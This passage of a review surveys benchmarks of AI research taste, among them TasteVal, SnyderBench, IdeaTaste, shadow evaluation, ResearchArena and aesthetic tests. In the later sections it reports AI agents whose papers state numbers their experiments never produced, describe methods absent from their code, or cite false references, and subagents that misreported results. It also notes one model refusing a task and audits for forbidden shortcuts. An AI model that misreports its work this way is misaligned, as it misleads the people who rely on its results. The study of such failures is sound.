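At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn saw large differences between experts, so a single attempt could have made the baseline very low. Taking the best attempt also makes the comparison harder for the models, because a model's score averages all six of its runs per task, while an expert's bad attempt doesn't count if another expert did better. But experts made an average of three attempts per task, so the best one may still fall well short of what the leading specialist in that area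 could do.

### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The compute multiplier measures how efficiently a Researcher uses its computing:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach it

A GPU hour is an hour of work by a chip such as the H100. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the expert reaches a final score after 40 GPU hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that needs all 40 hours to match the expert's score at 10 hours has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25x.

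A geometric mean combines the scores from separate runs and tasks, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x. Comparing models directly with experts works badly for very weak models and gives no credit for beating the experts' best score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest and newest models with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5 and convert the results into expert units.

The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares the final scores:

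performance multiplier = (model's score − naive score) / (expert's score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak solution. A model that scores halfway between the naive solution and the expert gets 0.5x, and one that beats the naive score by 1.5 times the expert's margin gets 1.5x.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
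| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval for the compute multiplier lies entirely above 1, the expert level. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but rescoring all models on the other seven hardly changes its multiplier (2.25x).

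The interval of 1.15 to 4.37 also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of experts. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multiplier many times with different samples of tasks and model runs, but they kept the experts' results fixed. Each task had only two or three experts, so a different group could have set a noticeably higher or lower baseline. Opus 5.5 probably matches good experts on tasks like these, but the figure of 2.3x is a rough estimate. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

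Two checks support the basic result. In the first, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone, including the coding, and its multiplier was 0.80x, compared with 0.84x when it worked through the Coder. Splitting the work therefore doesn't seem to hold models back, although the margin of error is large. In the second, an auditor checked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the validation data, and flagged none in the final submissions of the four newest models. However, the auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5, and people reviewed only the cases it flagged, so it could have missed tricks that Opus 5.5 tends not to detect.

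A second comparison with experts had a similar result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery in another model. They also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods did better than the researchers' methods, and giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results. In the full paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas, given more time, resources and incentive. As in TasteVal, the goal was to score well on measures that somebody else had chosen.

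### Why one trend is so much faster than the other

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). On the same runs, the performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8).

Most of the difference probably comes from diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of computing adds 0.15 to the final score, on a scale where the expert ends at 1. A Researcher that uses its computing twice as efficiently as the expert then ends at 1.15, one that is four times as efficient at 1.30, and one that is eight times as efficient at 1.45. With *M* for the compute multiplier,

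final score = 1 + 0.15 × log₂ *M*

An eightfold gain in efficiency improves the result by less than 50%. The real figures are similar. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the performance multiplier rose by a factor of 1.6.

The scoring rule can also turn a small lead into a large multiplier, because the run with the lower final score counts as having needed all 40 hours, even if it stopped improving long before. If a model and an expert reach almost the same score after 20 hours and then stop improving, the model's multiplier is 2x (40/20) if its score is slightly higher and 0.5x (20/40) if it is slightly lower. The rule is the same for models and experts, but it exaggerates the change when models move from just behind the experts to just ahead of them, as they did in 2026. This may account for part of the acceleration.

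Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the three-month figure by dropping the newest models, comparing every model directly with the experts, and fitting different curves. The typical doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, so the acceleration is not due to one or two unusual models. The performance multiplier may have accelerated too, but by too little to detect with so few models. The most likely date for a change in its trend was also 11 December 2025, though the evidence for a change was weak (*p* = 0.12).

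The compute multiplier indicates how far AI could stretch a limited supply of chips, but the slower trend is more relevant to the quality of the finished result, where the best model leads the experts by 14%.

### How the models and the experts worked

The experts' best runs contained about 49 experiments on average, and Opus 5.5's runs about 24. The experts typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 often bundled several training runs into one experiment. Fable 5.1 rarely gave up on an idea halfway and usually cancelled an experiment only when software broke. The experts cancelled more than five experiments per run, and Opus 5.5 fewer than two.

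Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result could be due to chance. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training involves random choices. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the score varied.

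Not repeating experiments can mislead a researcher, because the best of many scores is often just a lucky one, and the researcher may then build on a change that does nothing. Fable 5.1 still did about as well as the experts, possibly because the TasteVal tasks have deliberately low noise in their scoring, so repeating experiments uses computing for little benefit. In fields with noisier measurements, failing to repeat experiments could do much more harm.

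Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and sort 540 final submissions by models into four classes. *Tuned* submissions adjust the settings of a known recipe, *composed* ones combine known components in a new way, *modified* ones change a component's structure, and *invented* ones contain a component that doesn't exist in the literature. Claude classed none of the 540 as invented, and a search through about 1,600 experiments, including failed ones, from the most efficient runs found no inventions either.

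The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The result therefore doesn't show a gap between models and experts. Inventing something may not be a good way to maximise a score in forty hours on one chip. The result does mean that TasteVal contains almost no evidence about originality, and that a model could exceed the expert baseline without being original.

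### Thinking longer and predicting results

Claude Opus 5 did better when it reasoned more, with a compute multiplier of 0.58x at the low reasoning setting, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the maximum. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that had to generate 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while an experiment ran. It read much more of the literature, often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result, and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early, as careful researchers do. On the six tasks used for this comparison, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary one at maximum reasoning, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra gain could be due to chance.

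More reasoning did not help in another test that scores judgment by outcomes. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 502 decisions from records of agents' work in software engineering and machine learning. In some cases, two attempts at the same task started the same way and then took different directions, and only one succeeded. In others, an agent abandoned one direction and finished the task with another. The tested model saw the record up to the decision and chose between the two directions. It made each choice twice, with the order of the options swapped, and had to be correct both times, so guessing would score 25%.

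The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of being right, it knew about 46% of them (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.60). Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered its score by 0.2 points. Across 14 models, accuracy averaged 62.3% when the record already contained a decisive fact, but 21.0% when only substantial later work revealed which direction was better.

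The two results are compatible. In TasteVal, a model can use the extra thinking to plan a more informative experiment, and every round brings new results to think about. In the test by Pan and colleagues, the model has to choose at once and can't collect more evidence. Some of the hardest cases may also have had no foreseeable answer. Two human reviewers almost always agreed with the official answers, but they had already seen how each direction turned out.

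A Researcher that can reliably predict an experiment's result can save computing by not running it. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the TasteVal runs and asked models to predict the validation score of each, given the earlier experiments in the run and their scores. They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next. Always predicting the latest score gives an average error of 0.61, and random variation keeps any method from getting below about 0.21. The best models have closed half of that gap. At the current rate, models would close 90% of it by about October 2030. Prediction is improving much more slowly than the compute multiplier, so most of the recent gain in efficiency probably has other causes.

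In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, proposed small experiments based on recent papers and predicted the results. For each experiment, the model set a threshold and gave the probability that the result would pass it. Separate agents then ran the experiments.

Kanke scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if not), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on the overall pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the descriptions, predicted about as well as the one that had done the background research. The models showed some foresight, but no measurable benefit from having designed the experiments. There were no human forecasts for comparison, so it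 isn't clear how good 0.192 is.

*rTaste* also shows that counting "successful" experiments is a poor way to measure how well a model designs them, because a model can raise its pass rate just by setting easier tests. Four agents tested the same idea about a language model's errors, and all three model reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of the agents had set the passing threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and their experiments passed. The fourth had set it at 8 points, and its experiment failed.

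### When nobody reveals the scoring rule

Researchers often have to decide how to measure progress. To test this skill, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the validation data, the validation scores or the scoring rule. The Researcher knew only the goal and that somebody would score the final result.

On these four tasks, the compute multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14x to 0.06x for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 5 kept 49% of its normal efficiency (95% interval 19% to 104%), and Opus 4.5 kept 40% (13% to 110%). The best estimate is that efficiency roughly halved, but both intervals include 100%, so four tasks are too few to rule out no loss.

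In almost every run, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 both built their own test of progress. Opus 5 often looked for public data that matched its guess about how the final scoring would work. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for an unknown test takes judgment, and Opus 5, the newer model, seems to have done it better.

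The experts never attempted these versions. Opus 5's 0.54x compares a model that lacked the scoring rule with experts who had it, so it understates how the model would do against experts who also lacked it. Giving experts the same four versions would be the most useful extension of the study. If their efficiency also halved, the models' loss would reflect the difficulty of the problem, but if it fell by only a tenth, the models would have a weakness that doesn't show when the scoring rule is clear.

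### Is this taste?

Critics, including the AI researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, objected to calling this skill taste. One good reason to object is that a scientist's taste usually refers to their choice of problems, and TasteVal supplies the problem and a number to maximise. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) calls such work "number-go-up tasks" and points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, and why.

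Jaffe and Sherburn largely accept this limit. They count picking interesting problems as part of research taste but don't claim to measure it. They also acknowledge that their tasks are unusually easy to verify, with scoring that typically takes under ten minutes, and that leading AI companies work at a far larger scale than one chip.

A Researcher in TasteVal never chooses its own subject, but Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, link to P-Zero Research's announcement and describe the finding as being about AI's "ability to self-direct research". Jaffe and Sherburn also go beyond what they measured when they make a forecast. They put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development, and assume that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the skills they measured. The share of simulations in which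 better research taste alone makes progress accelerate without further help then rises from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and TasteVal provides no evidence for the assumption about choosing problems.

The results count against the broader objection that even the measured part is just optimisation, in which a model tries many things and keeps whatever raises the score. Efficient runs more often combined ideas from different sources, while most submissions in the least efficient runs were tuned versions of known recipes. Older models such as o1 mostly kept adjusting the settings of their first valid solution. Opus 5 also improved when it thought more on the same computing budget, which wouldn't happen if success depended only on the number of attempts.

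An average experiment by Opus 5.5 used well over an hour of a 40-hour budget, so the model could not try every option and had to choose among them. That takes judgment, but only about how to reach a given goal, and progress toward that goal can be checked quickly. "Experimental taste" is a fair name for this skill as long as the word "experimental" is kept. "Efficiency at experiments with a given goal" would be clumsier but harder to misread.

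## Can models choose good questions and carry a study through?

TasteVal's researchers, human and AI, started from a problem and a scoring rule that somebody else had chosen. Many scientists divide the work with AI similarly. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest directions, but they typically supplied the specific research question themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. A model working without that help would have to find a question worth answering and notice whether its study was making progress.

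### Better designs, less valuable questions

SnyderBench, published in November 2026, compares models' research proposals with the work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics. Hall and Myers gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. Each model then tried 15 times to propose a study of cause and effect in American politics. Together, the models produced over 260 usable proposals.

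The graders were language models and doctoral students in American politics. They compared a model's proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They chose which design would answer its question more convincingly and, separately, which study would teach more about something important if nobody knew the answer yet.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's in 9% of comparisons. Almost every model released before 2026 did worse than Snyder, and almost every model released since has done better. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, a comparison that can't separate the effects of the policy from those of whatever led the states to adopt it. Newer models look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decides where a policy applies.

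The comparison favors the models in two ways. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for showing cause and effect have risen since. The published studies also had to use existing data, whereas a proposal can assume that the data are available and that the natural experiment will prove valid.

Even the newest models mostly lost to Snyder on the value of their questions. This comparison favors Snyder because Hall and Myers chose highly cited Snyder papers, whose questions other researchers had already shown they cared about. The models' proposals were not filtered this way.

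The human graders also showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. This doesn't cancel the models' loss. Suppose that each grader prefers Snyder's question in 65% of pairs, for personal reasons unrelated to anyone else's. Two graders would then agree on

0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545

or 54.5% of pairs, hardly more than if they had tossed coins, although the models clearly lose on average. But it becomes much less certain what the loss means. Graders who can't agree on which questions are better may still lean towards Snyder because of something else that the papers share, such as familiar topics or the way a condensed paper reads.

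As in TASTE, weak agreement limits how well even a perfect model could score. SnyderBench is therefore much better evidence of how well models design research than of how well they choose questions.

Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a meaningful idea. They suggest it might be a "relational good", something people value because a human created it. The graders didn't know who wrote each proposal, so this explanation works only if they could often guess. A simpler possibility is that the graders needed to talk to each other, as the researchers did for Anthropic's TASTE, which also kept only strongly confident ratings. Repeating SnyderBench with discussion and this confidence filter would show whether question quality in political science is impossible to measure or only difficult.

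### Predicting what a field will study

Another way to judge a choice of question is to look at what researchers went on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with 11,566 papers that researchers in those areas released between January and August 2026. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals across all the experiments. The main results compare groups of 300 proposals, each group written by one model under one set of instructions.

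The first score, citation matching, compares reference lists. The similarity of two documents is the number of sources they share divided by the number of different sources they cite between them. For each proposal, Zhong and colleagues find the 2026 paper with the most similar references, and for each 2026 paper, the most similar proposal. With *A* and *B* for the averages of these two sets of similarities,

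citation matching = 2*AB* / (*A* + *B*)

The score is low if either average is low, so a group can't do well by imitating one small part of the field. Zhong and colleagues find the human level by comparing each 2026 paper with the other 2026 papers in the same way.

The agents reached about 26% of the human level, which compares their overlap score with the human one and isn't the share of the right sources they chose. In research on machine learning systems, the human level is 21%, roughly the score of two papers that each cite 20 sources and share 7 (7 of 33 distinct sources). The best group of proposals scored 5%, which corresponds to sharing 2 sources (2 of 38).

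The second score, idea matching, compares summaries with five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A model grader checks each 2026 paper against the five proposals most similar to it and decides which parts match. Rare matches count for more. If a share *p* of human papers match another human paper on some part, that part has the weight

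*w* = −log₂ *p*

The score gives rarer matches more weight. In the field of machine learning systems, 43% of papers match another paper on motivation, so a match there has a weight of 1.2. Only 4% match on approach, so a match there has a weight of 4.6. The agents reached 18% of the human level on this score.

Both percentages probably make the agents look worse than they are, because there are fewer proposals than papers. In the field of machine learning systems, each human paper could resemble any of 5,187 other papers but only 300 proposals. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this mattered by having two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level, so the smaller number of proposals explains only part of the gap.

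Timing is harder to correct for. The researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could read one another's work and react to the same new developments, while the agents' library ended in December 2025. Human researchers limited to that library would probably also have fallen short of the human level, but the study had no such group, so the size of this effect is unknown. Four of the six models may also have seen some of the 2026 papers in training. This doesn't seem to have helped them, because the two older models, which could not have seen the papers, matched more human ideas.

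### Does the score reward following fashion?

The IdeaTaste benchmark gives a proposal a high score if other researchers had the same idea, so an idea too original for anyone else to have pursued scores close to zero. Zhong and colleagues describe the benchmark as a measure of how well agents anticipate a research community's choices, and say a high score doesn't imply better research.

In the paper's own data, whether a proposal matched a human idea had little to do with its rated quality. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing their sources. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which matched among the fewest, received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the human papers. Proposals that matched a paper averaged 39.2, and those that matched none averaged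 37.9.

Zhong and colleagues reply that reviewers also rated the unmatched proposals as less likely to succeed. On this rating, proposals trailed papers by 15 points when they had a counterpart and by 26 when they didn't. If agents were finding good ideas that the field had overlooked, the unmatched proposals should have scored higher.

The ratings are reasonable evidence that the agents' unusual ideas were not good ones that researchers had overlooked, but they have two weaknesses. The reviewers saw abstracts, and a paper's abstract describes finished work, often with the results, so it looks more likely to succeed than a plan. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so in practice they were often not blind. The 26% therefore shows that agents choose differently from researchers. The reviewers' ratings suggest that most of the models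 also choose worse, but it is hard to say by how much.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find a community's directions more easily than its specific approaches, but this is true mainly of agents that got help with the direction. In one analysis, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote as many proposals on automated research as the field had papers. The human papers covered 200 tasks. Agents that chose freely covered 36, while agents that were assigned topics covered 125, or 192 if they could also see earlier proposals. The agents that chose freely worked without knowledge of each other, so the repetition doesn't make any single proposal bad. But a laboratory that let a thousand copies of one model choose their own questions would get a narrow research programme.

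The gap in approaches is also less serious than it looks, because one problem can have several good solutions. Some large models use only a few of their component networks at a time, and fetching a component that isn't in fast memory causes delays. One 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that selects components so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which components it would need next. The agent's idea counts as a miss, although the comparison doesn't show that it would work less well. SnyderBench compared how convincing designs were, whereas IdeaTaste checks whether two approaches are the same, so models can do well on the first and badly on the second.

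### Six days on somebody else's question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced shadow evaluation, which tests how well an agent carries out a study once it has a good question. The agent receives the central question of a strong paper that isn't yet public, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

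This avoids the main weaknesses of ordinary peer review as a test of AI. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, ten submissions give a 65% chance that at least one is accepted (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

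The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. For each of two questions, an agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and more for experiments on specialised chips. The first question was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality down into traits and control them by changing the model's internal numbers. The second was how to build an alarm for when a certain type of prediction model has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers.

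The researchers who wrote the original papers scored the two results 2 and 1 out of 6, "reject" and "strong reject". Kapoor pointed out in Nature's news report on the study, which Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) carries in Chinese translation, that the experiment did not test the part of research taste that involves choosing the question. The low scores therefore reflect how the agents handled good questions that experts had given them.

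The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, 9 of 11 surveyed collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The experts found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents also gave up attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

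### Settling too early

The agent working on personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It stopped exploring after five hours, because the first method had shown some basic positive results. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and decided to write a paper arguing that the task couldn't be done. It never changed course again, although most of its time was left. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

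Both relied on small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. Such tests make it easy to discard a good idea. Suppose three approaches all work, but each test has only a 30% chance of detecting this. The chance of wrongly discarding all three is 0.7³, or 34%. With tests that detect a working approach 80% of the time, it is 0.2³, or less than 1%. The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

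Some of the rejections were correct. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on the alarm, wrote that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The mistake was to conclude from a few failures that no signal inside the model could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

Extended reasoning helped. In pilot runs without it, the same model skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the team didn't send them to the experts.

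### Was the self-review too lenient?

The agents could ask a separate copy of the model to review the paper using a conference form. In about fifteen rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, but they were milder than the experts' reviews. They usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. That rating suggests that a paper needs repairs, but these papers needed new experiments or a new approach.

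The self-review also found many of the right faults. One was that six failed signals did not prove that a better one was impossible, which was Nguyen's main objection. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them. Both agents also gave too much weight to an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, when it recommended accepting early drafts.

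In these results, the model could often identify what was wrong with a study, but it was much worse at deciding which faults mattered most and what to do about them. Even its ability to find faults is uncertain, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have got both right.

### Would a better harness have helped?

Cong Lu co-created the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that automates research from the first idea to the finished paper. According to Huxiu, Lu told Nature that the study's harness gave the agents too little guidance, and that a stricter one, like the AI Scientist's, could easily have fixed some of the problems. Before the runs, 11 of the 12 collaborators had also thought a better harness would or might prevent a failure.

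Kirgis and colleagues had tried to rule this out by repeating the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The new agent found data from a real case of changing conditions, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. These results make it unlikely that a fault specific to OpenClaw explains the failures. They don't address Lu's point, because Lu recommended a harness built for research and Codex is a general-purpose one.

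Lu is probably right about some of the faults. A harness can easily enforce a page limit, which both papers exceeded, or prevent an agent from finishing early. Early commitment is harder to prevent. The team set a minimum of 48 hours for exploration but allowed a subagent to approve stopping sooner. Removing that exception would have kept the agents exploring without improving their tests. Sakana AI acknowledges that its own system sometimes produces naive or underdeveloped ideas.

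A harness that controls when a model explores, when it starts over and which criticisms it takes seriously supplies some of the judgment that the test is meant to measure. This doesn't matter to a user who only wants a good paper, but anyone who wants to know what the model can do should run it in several harnesses and report how much the results differ.

The study has other limits: it covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that their known position in the debate about AI automating its own development could influence how they conduct such research. The reviews are so specific about the faults that bias is unlikely to explain the scores. The study's age is a bigger concern. Claude Opus 5.5 is almost three times as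 efficient as Opus 4.8 on TasteVal, but that doesn't show whether it would also abandon a failing approach sooner.

### Papers that look better than the work behind them

ResearchArena leaves more of the choice to the agent. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents only short guidelines and a field, such as computer vision or operating systems. The agents found their own questions, ran experiments and wrote papers. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total.

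The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reads only the manuscript, gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. Human submissions to the ICLR conference averaged 5.42 when Zhang and colleagues weighted accepted and rejected papers by the conference's acceptance rate. The three agents then reviewed every paper again with access to its code and logs, and two people inspected each one.

| Agent | Score from manuscript | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts its own files | False references | Experiments too small |
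|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The papers that contradicted their own files reported numbers the experiments had not produced, or described methods the code did not contain. Codex reported its work far more honestly than the others, but many of its papers were small pilot studies and were presented as such. No paper reached the standard of a leading conference.

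The code and logs may not account for the whole drop in scores, because the second round also used different reviewers and instructions. Having the same reviewer score each paper with and without the files would isolate the effect of the files. The human inspection is stronger evidence, since anyone can check whether a number in a paper matches the one in the results file.

The manuscript score was also a weak measure of quality in human papers. Accepted ICLR papers averaged only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, compared with 1.52 points in the human reviewers' scores. The human gap would be expected to be larger, because those scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Even so, a 0.25-point gap is too small for the manuscript score to support the claim that Claude Code's papers were as good as the average submission.

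A lack of computing power doesn't explain the weak experiments, because Codex's scores did not consistently improve when Zhang and colleagues gave it much more powerful chips for the eight fields that needed them. The agents also spent almost none of their time revising their work. All three models date from early 2026 or before. Their rates of false reporting varied so much that false reporting is probably not a fixed feature of AI research agents.

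ResearchArena provides less evidence about how agents choose questions, because its human inspectors deliberately left out novelty and concentrated on what they could verify. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) addresses that choice. A coding agent repeatedly formed its own question and completed a paper without any research input from people. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline verdicts for a workshop, but rated their novelty and generality low. These ratings are weak evidence, because nobody had calibrated the reviewers against human decisions and model graders are unreliable judges of novelty. In development runs, the kind of research the agent produced also changed with the one or two sentences that set the area. A fair test of whether a model chooses good questions would therefore have to vary those sentences, to measure how much of the choice comes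 from the person who wrote them.

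## Do models show taste in writing, images and design?

Shumer's essay describes an agent that changes whatever it doesn't like about an app's look or feel. Doing this well requires recognising the better of two versions, producing a good one, and improving it by revision. A person can have one of these abilities without the others, like a critic who can't paint, and most experiments on models measure only one. A test suite can't determine whether a design is beautiful, so experimenters rely on people's preferences, and the results depend heavily on whose preferences they use.

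### Recognising better work

*Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the best and worst image in each of 400 small sets. The images in a set have similar subjects, and the sets are drawn from fine art, photography and illustration. Ten experts judged each set independently, and their consensus determined the correct answers. A model gets credit for a set only if it picks both images correctly three times, with the images in a different order each time. The strongest of 26 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded on 26.5% of the sets, compared with 68.9% for human experts. Models had particular trouble with illustration, and their choices depended on the order of the images.

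The scoring is strict. In a set of three images, the average size, random guessing would earn credit about once in 216 tries (1/6 cubed). But a model that was right 64% of the time in each order, with independent errors, would also score only 26% (0.64³). The low score therefore reflects inconsistency as well as poor choices, though changing favourites when the images are reordered also suggests weak taste. All the models date from May 2026 or earlier.

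Models are much better at predicting a crowd's average opinion. In *Undertone* (2026), a panel of six open models rated 3,000 photographs, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the crowd's average. On a second collection, the correlation was 0.61. Ranking thousands of varied photographs is probably easier than choosing among three competent pictures of the same thing. Scores are also a poor substitute for direct choices. When Feng and colleagues had eight experts do both, the rankings implied by the experts' scores poorly matched their direct comparisons.

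*AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested all three abilities on web pages. The researchers damaged the design of pages by breaking specific rules about spacing, colour or typography. When shown both versions, Claude Opus 5 identified the damaged one 91% of the time. It named the right kinds of fault and located all of them in only 24.7% of cases, which was still the highest rate of any model. Two Qwen models that scored pages one at a time gave the damaged version the same overall score as the original in more than 80% of cases.

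An attractive image can be wrong for its purpose. *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can judge an image's suitability in 301 scenarios that specify a use. Models specialised in aesthetics were not reliably good at this.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested whether 14 general models could pick which of two pieces of writing people preferred. They averaged 53.9%, slightly better than chance. Reward models, which developers train on human choices to score texts, averaged 58.2%, and the best reached 81.8% in English. General models did better in Fein, Russo and colleagues' *LitBench* (2025), which uses 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with the human preference 73% of the time, and two specially trained reward models did so 78% of the time.

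Those preferences came mostly from ordinary readers. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) combined four collections of expert verdicts with one of crowd votes. A small model trained on 1,000 paragraphs before and after professional editing averaged 74.3% at predicting the preferences in all five collections, while GPT-4o scored 40.9% and the reasoning model o3 scored 64.3%. But the trained model scored only 51% on the crowd votes. Its training on professional edits didn't help it predict the public's preferences, although crowd votes may also be too noisy to predict, since no system reached 60% on them.

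### Blind tests of prose

The public and the experts can also disagree about whether a person or a model writes better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers from leading American writing programmes and three models from 2024 write passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors. The readers were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They saw one human and one AI passage without labels and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. In a second condition, the team fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

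The study reports its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) and the human text's odds are the inverse, so

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)]²

When judging quality, trained writers chose prompted AI prose over human writing 27% of the time, which is odds of 0.36. The table gives all the results in this form. The odds ratio for this comparison is 0.13, which can be misread as an eightfold preference for human writing.

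| Readers | Prompted AI, closer in style | Prompted AI, better written | Fine-tuned AI, closer in style | Fine-tuned AI, better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

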